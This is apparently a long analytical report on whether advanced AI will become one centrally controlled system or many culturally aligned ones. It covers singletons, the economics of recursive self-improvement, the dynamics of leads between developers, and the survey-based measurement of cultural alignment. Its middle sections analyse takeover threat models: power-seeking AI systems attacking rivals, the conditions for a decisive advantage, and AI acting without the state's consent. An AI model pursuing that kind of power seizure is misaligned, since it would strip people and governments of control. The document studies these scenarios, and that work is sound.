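# One Global AI or Many Culturally Aligned Ones: Convergence, Fragmentation and Firewalled AI Ecosystems

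## The question and the terms it uses

Advanced AI may end up as one centrally controlled system serving the whole world, or as several systems that carry the values of different cultures, states or ideologies, perhaps with barriers between them. Much of the older writing on the subject assumed a single winner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for the resulting world order, in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent threats to its own supremacy. The alternative is a multipolar outcome, a lasting situation in which several AI systems, or the groups that control them, hold roughly comparable power.

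People who argue for several AI systems often start from culture. Nathan Gardels, in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, argues that human values are too diverse to fit one universal model. He contrasts the sovereign individual of Silicon Valley with the socially embedded person of Confucian, Buddhist and Daoist thought, and admits he is simplifying. He also finds differences within the West. Arthur Mensch, co-founder of the French AI company Mistral, told the New York Times that French and American values "differ in subtle but important ways" and that American models are shaping how people everywhere understand the world.

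Mensch also complained that without a European champion, the United States sets the road map and Europe falls into a "strategic dependency". That worry is about control, and it would remain even if every American model fit French culture perfectly. For the Chinese example, Gardels cites a 2023 rule from China's internet regulator that AI output "should embody core socialist values". The rule is good evidence of what the government demands but rather weak evidence of what more than a billion people believe.

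### Four questions in one

"One or many" therefore conflates four questions: how many systems there are, who controls them, whose values they reflect, and whether access between them is open.

The number of AI systems depends on what one counts as a system. A single model can power a thousand applications with different names, and a hundred separately owned models can be lightly edited copies of the same original. Control means the power to change a system, withdraw it or switch it off. Often a company has this power directly and a government has it indirectly, through its power over the company.

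In this report, a model's values are the regularities in its answers and actions, including what it recommends, what it declines to do, and which considerations it mentions or leaves out. A culturally aligned AI is one whose answers and actions fit the values of a particular population, which may differ from those of the population's government or the AI's developer.

Access also comes in degrees. A foreign user may be allowed to query a model but not to copy it. An access control is any rule or technical measure that determines who may use, copy or host an AI system. A firewall is a set of access controls along a political border that keeps foreign AI out, domestic AI in, or both.

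If each of the four questions had only two possible answers, there would be sixteen combinations. Some make little sense, since a world with one system has no second system to wall off. Even so, the usual debate covers only two of them: one system with one controller, one set of values and no walls, or many systems with many controllers, many sets of values and walls between them.

### Making a language model

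How developers build these systems determines where values and control enter them. Most are large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. With the right tools attached, they can carry out tasks in the same way.

In pretraining, the developer gathers a large body of text, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and trains the model to predict each token from the ones before it. The model is a formula with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, the penalty is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1, about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Over trillions of tokens, the training program nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers this penalty. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text in the style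 of its sources. Nobody has written down a set of values for the model at this stage, and any leanings it has come from the mix of texts the developer chose.

Pretraining also takes most of the money. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates that the largest Chinese training runs up to October 2026 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and counts only four Chinese models since mid-2024 with more than two trillion parameters. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) concludes that only a small number of countries can develop frontier models (the most capable of their time) and that the rest must adapt someone else's. OpenAI sells models that other countries would adapt, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the cost of the large runs also supports it.

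Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers, court rulings or a national school curriculum. It costs a small fraction of what pretraining costs and can change the model's manner and stated opinions considerably.

In preference training, people, or sometimes another model, compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. In a common version, the developer then fits a scoring formula so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)), where *a* and *b* are the two scores, and trains the model to produce answers that score highly. If raters split 60 to 40 over a question about filial duty, the fitted gap between the scores is about 0.4, and the training pushes the model towards the majority's answer for every user, including users who resemble the minority. The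 model's answers therefore depend partly on whom the developer hires as raters and in which countries.

Developers call fine-tuning and preference training together post-training. System instructions are added after post-training. They are text that the operator places before the user's words to set a role, a tone or a list of forbidden subjects. They don't change the model's parameters, and an operator can rewrite them in a minute. They may conflict with what a user asks, so the developer has to rank whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models' behaviour, sets out such a ranking and calls it a chain of command. System instructions can also be used to make a model less objective, and in *Our approach to the Model Spec* OpenAI promises never to use them in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose.

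A government that wants a model to reflect its population can therefore intervene at several points, which differ widely in cost. Which of them are open to it depends on whether it has the model itself or can only use it.

### Weights, copies and the stack

This training produces a file of numbers called weights, which for most purposes is another word for parameters. At one byte each, two trillion weights take up two terabytes and fit on a portable hard drive, but running the model takes a rack of expensive chips.

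A developer can keep the model file and sell answers through a website or an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program sends requests to another. The customer never holds the model, and the developer can alter it or cut the customer off. Alternatively, the developer can publish the file. Open weights are model parameters that anyone can download and run, and they cannot be recalled once released. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, notes that users can run such models on their own machines and fine-tune them, within the terms of the licence. ChinaTalk points out that open weights are not open source, because the training data, the pipeline that prepared it and the training code usually stay private. Users can modify the model indefinitely, but they do not get the means to make another and have to wait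 for someone else to release one.

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It doesn't require access to the other model's weights, so even closed models can be distilled. American companies accuse some Chinese developers of doing this without permission. According to Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disrupted attempts it traced to Zhipu and Moonshot, among others, while Moonshot has denied that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and attributed them to a new architecture. Distillation across borders makes it harder to count separate AIs, because a distilled model has its own weights and owner but gets some of its habits from a foreign model.

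Model weights are only one layer of the AI stack, which also includes chips, data centres, data, the online service and the applications built on it. An AI ecosystem is a set of chips, models, services, developers and users that depend mainly on one another. By that definition, the American and Chinese ecosystems of 2026 still overlap. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) mentions that Zhipu, which also trades as Z.AI, offers its models on Amazon's cloud, and an analyst quoted by Lin says Moonshot and Alibaba are among the Chinese developers that rely more heavily on data centres abroad. Mint's opinion piece *AI in the grip of state control?* describes the contest between states as moving up the stack, from chips to infrastructure to models. A state can be self-sufficient in one layer and wholly dependent on others in the next, so a claim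 to have "our own AI" should specify the layer.

### Three cases

Three arrangements show how independently the four questions can be answered. One exists as a pilot, another has most of its components in place, and the last is a thought experiment.

| | (a) One company's model with a different value setting for each country | (b) Fifty national models fine-tuned from the same foreign base model | (c) Two closed blocs whose models hold the same values |
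|---|---|---|---|
| How many systems? | One | Fifty sets of weights with one ancestor | Two |
| Who controls them? | The company, and behind it the state whose laws bind it | Each state controls its copy; the foreign developer controls the next version | Each bloc controls its own |
| Whose values? | Many, inside limits that the company draws | Fifty sets by design, over whatever the base model brings with it | One set |
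| Is access open? | Yes, for as long as the company serves the country | Yes for weights already released, with no guarantee for later ones | No |

Case (a) is roughly what OpenAI proposes to governments. In Estonia it is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods, and it wants all localised systems to respect local law and reflect local norms. OpenAI also sets limits on localisation. No country's version may enable persecution or mass surveillance. In ChatGPT, localisation may change language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented", and users must be told when local law forces an omission. Many people will find these limits reasonable, but a government that regards some historical or religious question as settled will see a balanced presentation as taking a side. OpenAI reports that governments ask for "sovereign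 AI they can build with us". Sovereign AI is a state's effort to control the AI it depends on, and it can mean anything from building models to hosting other people's. In case (a), however, the state has a say over the setting but not over whether the service continues.

In case (b) the state holds the model's weights. Fifty countries have not done this with a single base model, but suitable models are available. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls Chinese labs "the global default for open-weight AI", with Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek as the usual starting points for developers who want to modify a model and run it themselves. The institute is campaigning for more American releases, so it has reason to stress the Chinese lead. It also cites independent tests in which these models were easier than American ones to trick into breaking their safety rules.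 Fifty ministries that start from one such model all start with this weakness, however differently they fine-tune it. They also share any leaning from pretraining that fine-tuning did not change, and the only way to find out how much remains is to measure it. They cannot count on getting the weights of a successor model either. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen without them.

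Case (c) is possible because blocs can wall themselves off out of fear of each other's power, even when they agree about nearly everything their models should do. In a small real example, Ding and Anderson describe Tencent and Moonshot reducing the offensive hacking abilities of their newest models, months after Anthropic had confined its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations for defensive work. The firms reached much the same judgement about one danger while they and their countries remained rivals. This agreement is narrow, and commercial and legal pressure may explain it just as well as shared ethics does.

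Which of the three arrangements is the most plural depends on how plurality is judged. By number of systems, (b) is the most plural and (a) the least. By values, (a) ranks above (c), because a single company's adjustable model would serve cultural variety better than two hostile blocs that agree on values. For someone who fears concentrated power, (a) is the worst of the three, however well it adapts to local customs. Two people who both say they want "many AIs" can therefore disagree about all three arrangements.

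The question is urgent in late 2026 because both leading AI powers have moved to control foreign access to their best models. The United States did so in June, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts, and partly relaxed its controls two weeks later. China published draft controls in October, which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described as a proposal in early December. Countries that had planned on something like (a) or (b) now have to trust a foreign company's government as well as the company itself.

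## A single centrally controlled AI and the argument that one will prevail

### What counts as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that the agency at the top of a singleton can prevent threats to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human being, would qualify if nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans. A world dictator or a democratic world republic would also qualify. In his view, singletons could be good, bad or neutral. The agency might let people pursue quite different goals, as a liberal state does, and step in only to protect the basic order.

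A company that supplied all the world's AI could set prices and decide what its models refuse to do. It would still fall well short of being a singleton unless it could stop courts from breaking it up and governments from seizing its data centres.

The term "singleton" settles only the question about control, one of the four questions in "one or many". A world government that ran thousands of different AI systems would be a singleton without a single AI. If two hundred governments each ran a copy of the same model and could retrain or shut down their own copy, there would be one AI but no singleton.

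Rivals might also create a common agent by treaty, without any of them winning a race. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the leading American and Chinese AI systems design a joint successor called Consensus-1, which both governments accept because they believe it will keep the peace. Such an agent is a tool that two powers share until neither can withdraw and go back to its own AI, at which point it becomes a singleton.

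Bostrom describes other routes to a singleton that don't require a race. All advanced cultures might come to hold the same basic values, or a moral code might spread because its followers favour one another, which gives outsiders a reason to join. He counts both outcomes as singletons, using "agency" in a very broad sense. He also points to the long progression from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies, and thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. The trend is less consistent than that list suggests, since the United Nations had 51 member states in 1945 and has 193 now. Someone could reject everything in the argument that follows and still agree with Bostrom about the distant future.

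### The argument for one winner

The best-known argument does involve a race. It turns on what Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. AI progress feeds on itself, because better AI systems speed up the work of making still better ones.
2. The leader's lead is longer than the time its rivals need to catch up.
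3. The leader can turn that lead into control over the others.
4. The leader does so.

All four have to hold. Someone who gives each a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the conclusion at about 24 per cent.

### Does AI progress feed on itself?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, defended a strong form of this argument in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. He argued that evolution and human culture had improved minds slowly because their methods of improvement hardly changed, while an AI that rewrote its own thinking would also get better at making improvements. He thought a single project might pull far ahead of the rest of the world in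 weeks or even hours.

Hanson also expected AI to speed up growth, but he denied that the faster growth would stay in one place. He estimated that the human economy doubled every few hundred thousand years among foragers, roughly every thousand years under farming and every fifteen or so under industry. None of those changes gave one village or one factory control of the world, because the gains came from many innovations, most of them small, which other people copied. The history is less comforting than he made it sound, because the countries that industrialised first went on to conquer a large part of the rest, although there were several of them and it took generations.

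Economists have since turned the disagreement into something measurable. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stayed fixed. Their answer depends on algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computation to reach a given level of ability. They multiply three quantities:

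- how much algorithmic efficiency responds to research effort;
- how much effective research effort responds to more capable AI;
- how much AI capability responds to algorithmic efficiency.

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a one per cent change in another. If the product is greater than one, each round of improvement makes the next one proportionally faster. If it is less than one, the process gradually stops unless people keep adding researchers and chips. Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong, because even when a machine can design a better one, each further step can be so much harder that progress slows.

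They define capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining scores from many benchmarks. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year, so they set the first elasticity at 1. With capability defined this way, they put the third at about 6.5. The product then exceeds one if one extra ECI point raises effective research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

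They estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff have since estimated their own gain at fourfold. Dividing the natural logarithm of 4 by 16 gives 0.087, or about 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think that fourfold is very likely an overestimate. The gain over those 16 points would have had to be about tenfold or more to pass the threshold.

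This margin depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency is assumed to grow. The assumed tripling each year comes from a 2024 study, but the paper also lists a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year. With that estimate and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent estimate would exceed. The paper also describes its calibration as very rough and projects that the contribution of each extra point will keep growing.

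Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its research pace, but many people say that AI self-improvement has begun. Part of the dispute is about what the term means. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that some writers use it for any feedback from AI models into the making of new ones, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential or fully autonomous growth. In the weaker sense, self-improvement has clearly begun. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025. At OpenAI, the share of research computing used for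 internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. These are the companies' own figures, and lines of code and computing time are better measures of activity than of discovery.

Progress at the frontier sped up in 2024 but has shown no clear acceleration since. Epoch AI found that the pace nearly doubled after April 2024, from about 8 to about 15 ECI points a year, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Its later estimate is that the frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. If each point represents the same percentage gain in ability, a straight line means that ability doubles at regular intervals.

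*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI self-improvement like an epidemic, with a reproduction number that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above one, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. In this model, an AI developer's number can rise above one before any acceleration becomes visible, and progress can also be rapid while the number is below one. The pace of progress is therefore not a reliable sign of whether a developer has crossed the threshold.

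There are physical obstacles as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. An AI with excellent ideas would still have to wait for chips to test them. Shortages of good data could slow it too. METR's note finds none of the evidence for such bottlenecks overwhelming and does not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. On the fairest reading, feedback exists and is getting stronger, but nobody has shown that it is self-sustaining.

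### How long a lead lasts

Using AI to speed up AI research doesn't by itself produce a single winner. If every developer can use the latest AI for research, they all speed up. The leader extends its lead only if it keeps its best model to itself or uses it better than the others do.

Hanson thought AI projects would copy, hire and buy from one another, and trade with one another, so much that none could stay far ahead for long. He also expected a system built from widely shared parts to beat one developed in isolation. Yudkowsky doubted that parts of one artificial mind would fit into another. So far Hanson has been closer to right on this point, since distillation lets developers learn even from a rival's closed models.

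The record of the past few years also supports his view. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, and the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and models held it for a median of about seven weeks. This counts changes between models, so a company can replace its own model at the top. In Epoch AI's list of frontier models, for example, OpenAI's o1 follows its o1-mini, and o3-pro follows o3. Even so, the companies were close together at the end of April 2026, when Epoch AI scored GPT-5.5 Pro at 159 points and the strongest released models from Google, Anthropic and Meta at 157, 156 and 155, with overlapping margins of error.

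Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are further behind. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model available with earlier overall leaders and found the most recent date on which the leader was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, up from three in an earlier study covering 2023 to 2025. The gap is six months on a stricter test, which requires the open model's estimated score to be higher than the older leader's.

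The average gap was eight points. At 14 points a year, that is nearly seven months of frontier progress, which fits the stricter figure better. The true gap may be longer, since open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, and leading companies don't always release their best models. Unreleased models affect the seven-week figure too, because a company could be well ahead without any public ranking showing it.

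The answer changes if countries are competing rather than companies. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The lead passes quickly between American companies, so a government able to pool its companies' work would have a longer and steadier lead than any of them has alone. Whether that lead would be long enough for one AI to prevail depends on how much can happen in seven months.

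### What a few months are worth

Suppose all developers follow the same path and capability doubles every *d* months. A leader who is *L* months ahead is then 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the follower.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 months | 1.5 | 3.4 | 128 |
| 14 months | 2.2 | 11 | 16,384 |

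A four-month lead is a modest advantage in the middle column and a huge one in the last. In each column, however, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stays the same as long as the doubling time does. A follower that stays four months behind might, for example, always be half as capable as the leader.

Accelerating growth changes this, because the leader's capability advantage then widens even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. Suppose the first doubling takes four months, the next two months, and the next one month, with each taking half as long as the one before. A follower four months behind begins its first doubling just as the leader completes its own, so the leader is then ahead by a factor of 2. Three months later, the leader has doubled twice more and reached 8 times its starting level, while the follower has reached about 1.7 times, so the gap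 is a factor of nearly 5. At the end of the eighth month, the leader's capability would, in theory, be infinite, while the follower would just be finishing its first doubling.

Bostrom uses a similar example in *Superintelligence*. One project reaches human-level AI six months before the next. It then needs nine months to reach a crossover point, after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore becomes strongly superintelligent three months before its rival reaches the crossover point. Bostrom concludes that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage.

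Growth that heads for infinity on a fixed date is hard to achieve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that it requires the generation time, the time each feedback cycle takes, to shrink rapidly towards zero. If training and testing a successor always takes at least a month, a four-month lead allows at most four cycles, though that could still be a large advantage if each cycle brings a large gain. The paper also identifies a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity on a fixed date. Under that kind of growth, a fixed lead in time would also keep becoming more valuable.

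The leader and follower may also improve at different speeds. If the leader doubles its capability every three months and the follower every four, the ratio between their capabilities doubles each year. If those speeds are reversed because imitation is easier than discovery, a follower that starts at half the leader's capability catches up in a year.

None of these factors is a ratio of power, and benchmark scores are a poor substitute for one because the size of a lead depends on the scale used. The eight-point ECI gap is about the distance from GPT-5, at 150, to GPT-5.5, at 158. Dividing one score by the other puts the better model 5 per cent ahead, while the exponential scale used by Cunningham and colleagues puts it ahead by a factor of nearly 3,000. That scale suits their purpose because their result does not depend on the choice of scale.

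How much power a given gap confers depends on the contest. An hour's lead may decide the outcome when two sides are searching for the same flaw in a piece of software, but cleverness helps less in building power stations, because the cleverer side still has to do the physical construction. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could open large gaps in power over the world, but they do not estimate how large.

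### From a lead to control

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, offer a model of how a lead turns into control. It concerns AI systems that plan strategically and seek power. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival who has not yet put up a defence. The outcome depends on three lengths of time: the lag between the first system and the second, the time the first needs to prepare an attack, and the time the second needs to prepare a defence. There is one winner if

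attack time < lag + defence time.

The inequality favours the leader because the follower has to make up its lag before its defence begins. The leader wins if either the lag or the defence, on its own, takes longer than the attack.

The model can be used without knowing the true values, by assigning probabilities to the possible orderings of the lag, the attack time and the defence time. In one example, someone expects a lag of months and attacks and defences that take days. That person gives 92 per cent probability to orderings in which one winner is certain, so the probability of a single winner must be at least 92 per cent. With bell-shaped probability distributions, the probability of a single winner can be close to zero or close to 100 per cent. An average lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, all in the same unit, make a single winner practically certain. With averages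 of 15, 30 and 3, the probability is about 0.3 per cent.

The four-month open-weight lag can go into the same inequality. If an attack takes 12 months to prepare and a defence takes one, several systems survive, because 12 months is longer than the lag and the defence time combined (4 + 1). If an attack takes three months, the leader wins. The outcome depends on the attack time, and no one has data on that.

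Drawing on computer security, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards the view that attack is quicker than defence, at least where neither side has invested much. If a system has 100 flaws and attacker and defender each find one at random, the defender is safe only if both find the same flaw, which happens one time in a hundred. More investment improves defence, but slowly at first. A defender who has repaired 95 flaws still loses about 23 per cent of the time to an attacker who finds five. Only near-complete repair makes the system safe, and an AI that could find and fix almost every flaw would help the defender most.

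The model also implies, against Bostrom, that the shape of the final stretch doesn't matter. Both systems take equally long to go through it, so it doesn't affect the comparison. This follows from assuming that timing alone decides who wins, with a finished defence holding against any attacker, however strong. The two philosophers concede that the shape does matter if the odds depend on relative strength. In that case, the factors in the table directly affect who wins.

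The more rivals there are, the less likely it is that one will prevail. A would-be singleton has to beat each rival before that rival's defence is ready, and it has to divide its resources among them. If it had a 90 per cent chance of beating each one, and the results were independent, its chance of beating them all would be 66 per cent with four rivals and 35 per cent with ten. But the results may well not be independent. Fifty national models fine-tuned from one base model might all be vulnerable to the same attack, so they could count as a single rival.

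Even a successful attack on other AI systems would not give the leader the second of the singleton's powers, control over taxes and territory. That requires cooperation or force in the physical world, where AI's effects have so far been slow. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Cunningham and colleagues also consider it plausible that self-sustaining acceleration would begin in narrow skills, such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, while progress on messier work lagged. The leader might therefore be very good at breaking into networks without being especially good at running a country.

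A dominant AI would also depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States. The leading developer may be a company, but the state that hosts it controls the land, the electricity and the police. A lead in AI could become control over the world only if that state used the lead itself or the AI could act without the state's consent. The first seems much more likely in the near term.

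### Would the leader use it?

Bostrom observes that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to stop others from catching up. Whether it would do so is a question about motives and risks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat the choice as a gamble. Let *V* be the value to the leader of attacking and winning, *F* of attacking and failing, and *N* of leaving its rivals alone. A leader who maximises expected value attacks when its chance of success is above

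(*N* − *F*)/(*V* − *F*).

If *V* is 100, *N* is 40 and *F* is 20, a chance of success just over 25 per cent is enough. If failure means a ruinous war, with *F* at −200, the leader needs more than 80 per cent. If a failed attack is no worse than doing nothing, any chance of success is enough. The model defines its AI systems as power-seeking, so it cannot be evidence that a real leader would want to attack. It is better evidence about deterrence, since making failure worse should make an attack less likely, whoever the leader is.

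In the closest historical case, the United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. This is limited evidence about AI, because the United States had reasons for restraint that a government leading in AI might not have. The American stock was small in the early years, the Soviet army was strong in Europe, and an attack would have killed vast numbers of people. A government that could corrupt a rival's training runs with no deaths and a fair chance of never being found out would be far more tempted to act.

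Doubt about who is ahead also discourages attack. A leader that is unsure of its position has to fear that an unseen rival will strike while the leader prepares its own attack, so defence becomes the better investment. Companies that keep their strongest models to themselves create this doubt, whatever their reasons.

Fear can also give a leader that only wants to be safe some of the same reasons to attack as one that wants to rule, because a rival it leaves alone may overtake it and show less restraint. A bargain would often be better for both sides than a fight, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, give two reasons why rivals may fail to reach one. Each side has private information about its own strength and a motive to misrepresent it, and neither can trust the other to keep the agreement once breaking it becomes advantageous. A treaty could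 solve both problems if the two sides could inspect each other's systems and neither could break the agreement in secret.

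## What it means to align an AI with a culture

A country can control its own AI and still have one that doesn't reflect its people. Whether the AI reflects them depends on what counts as fitting a culture, and people who ask for culturally aligned AI often mean different things by it.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, asked an Anthropic model how someone from Russia would answer a survey question on whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. The model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74 per cent and "morally acceptable" less than 1 per cent. When pollsters asked Russians the same question, 42 per cent chose "morally acceptable" and about 31 per cent chose "morally unacceptable".

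A developer who wanted to correct this answer could aim at any of four targets:

- the population's average values, in which case the model should lean towards "acceptable";
- the spread of its values, so that the model also reflects the 31 per cent who disagree and the people who chose neither answer;
- official doctrine, meaning whatever the state teaches or requires, regardless of what people tell pollsters;
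- the local knowledge and manners that go with the language, such as what Russian law says about marriage or how to raise the subject politely with an older stranger.

Janowicz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Truth?*, give a formal definition that has room for all four. A system is aligned with a place if, for every question, the distribution of its outputs *S* is close enough to the locally appropriate distribution *L*:

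*D*(*L*, *S*) < ε

Here *D* is a measure of difference and ε is the tolerance. The hard part is deciding who supplies *L*. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether a shop will sell the decongestant pseudoephedrine without a prescription, and a lawyer can supply *L*. Another example is the status of Kashmir, where the choice is political. Google Maps draws different borders depending on where the user is, which in practice means deferring to governments. A resident of Kashmir may agree with neither map.

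Knowing a language well doesn't give a model the values of its speakers. *Aligning AI with Culture*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that India's BharatGen project built a model with a quarter of its training data in Indic languages, compared with about 0.01 per cent in a typical large model. That should help with Marathi grammar and local references, but it would take a separate test to show whether the model weighs duty to parents as Indians do. When Durmus and colleagues asked their questions in Russian, the answers stayed closer to American, Canadian and European opinion than to Russian. A later study, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), found that the language of the question can shift answers significantly towards a particular country. Even then, language is an imprecise proxy for a country's culture, since Arabic would have to represent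 Egypt, Jordan and Morocco at once.

### Turning survey answers into a score

Most measurements of cultural alignment rely on the World Values Survey, whose researchers have spent decades asking many of the same questions of large national samples in some 120 countries and territories. Durmus and colleagues combined 353 of its questions with 2,203 from the Pew Research Center. For each question, they recorded the probability a language model gave each answer and the share of a country's respondents who chose it. Their similarity score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two distributions, averaged over the questions.

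Suppose a country divides 0.7/0.2/0.1 between "agree", "neither" and "disagree", while the model's probabilities are 0.2/0.5/0.3. Call these distributions *p* and *q*, and let *m* be the midpoint between them, 0.45/0.35/0.2. The distance is

√( ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*) )

The two sums are 0.185 and 0.199. Half their total is 0.192, and the square root of that is 0.44, so the similarity is about 0.56. The score ranges from 0 for distributions with no option in common to 1 for identical distributions. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, the same example gives 0.64, so scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same formula.

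The score can also favour a model that leaves out minority opinion. A model that always answered "agree" would ignore 30 per cent of this country, yet its similarity would be 0.59, slightly higher than that of the model that spread its answers. The score also takes no account of the order of the options. If everyone in a country agrees strongly, a model that merely agrees and one that disagrees strongly both score 0. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. For the model that spread its answers in the toy example, three-tenths of the answers move one step and two-tenths move two, a total of 0.7 steps out of a possible 2, or a similarity of 0.65. The model that always agrees scores 0.80 on this measure. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, reports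 several distances side by side, which at least shows when a result depends on the choice of formula.

Another approach places countries and models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, a chart that political scientists draw from ten survey questions, and measures the distance between them. One axis runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance and participation. Each position on the map is an average, so it doesn't show how much the answers vary. On a ten-point scale, a country where everyone chooses 5 gets the same average as one where half choose 1 and half choose 9.

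### What the surveys have found

By default, the answers of Anthropic's 2023 model were closest to public opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. The model could also favour one answer far more heavily than any of these populations did. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35 per cent, whereas 41 per cent of Americans and 83 per cent of Russians chose the economy.

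In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023, published in PNAS Nexus in 2024), Tao, Viberg and colleagues placed five OpenAI models on the map among 107 countries and territories. They asked each of the ten questions in up to ten wordings. All five models leaned towards self-expression. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The researchers then told the models to answer as someone born and living in a given country, a technique they call cultural prompting. This cut GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and improved the fit for 71 per cent of countries. It brought the model closer to Jordan, at 0.36 units, but moved it further from Finland, to 2.43.

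In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), the models' answers for different countries clustered near the middle of nearly every scale. Newer models do much better. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash on the map's ten questions for 40 countries, asking for a probability for every option instead of a single choice. With no country named, the models were 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest surveyed position. Naming the country cut this distance to between 0.15 and 0.24 units, a reduction of 60 to 70 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for GPT-4o in the earlier study. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different scales, countries and ways of asking. The models also mostly kept countries as far apart as the survey does.

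The models were less accurate about how values had changed over time. When a question named a country but no year, their answers best matched a survey 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one, and adding the year barely helped. In the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the typical model captured between 45 and 68 per cent of the movement. In the six countries whose values had reversed direction, the four models reproduced the reversal in four of 24 cases. The largest errors on current values were mostly in East and South-East Asia. Of all 40 countries, the models were least accurate on Thailand and most accurate on Iran.

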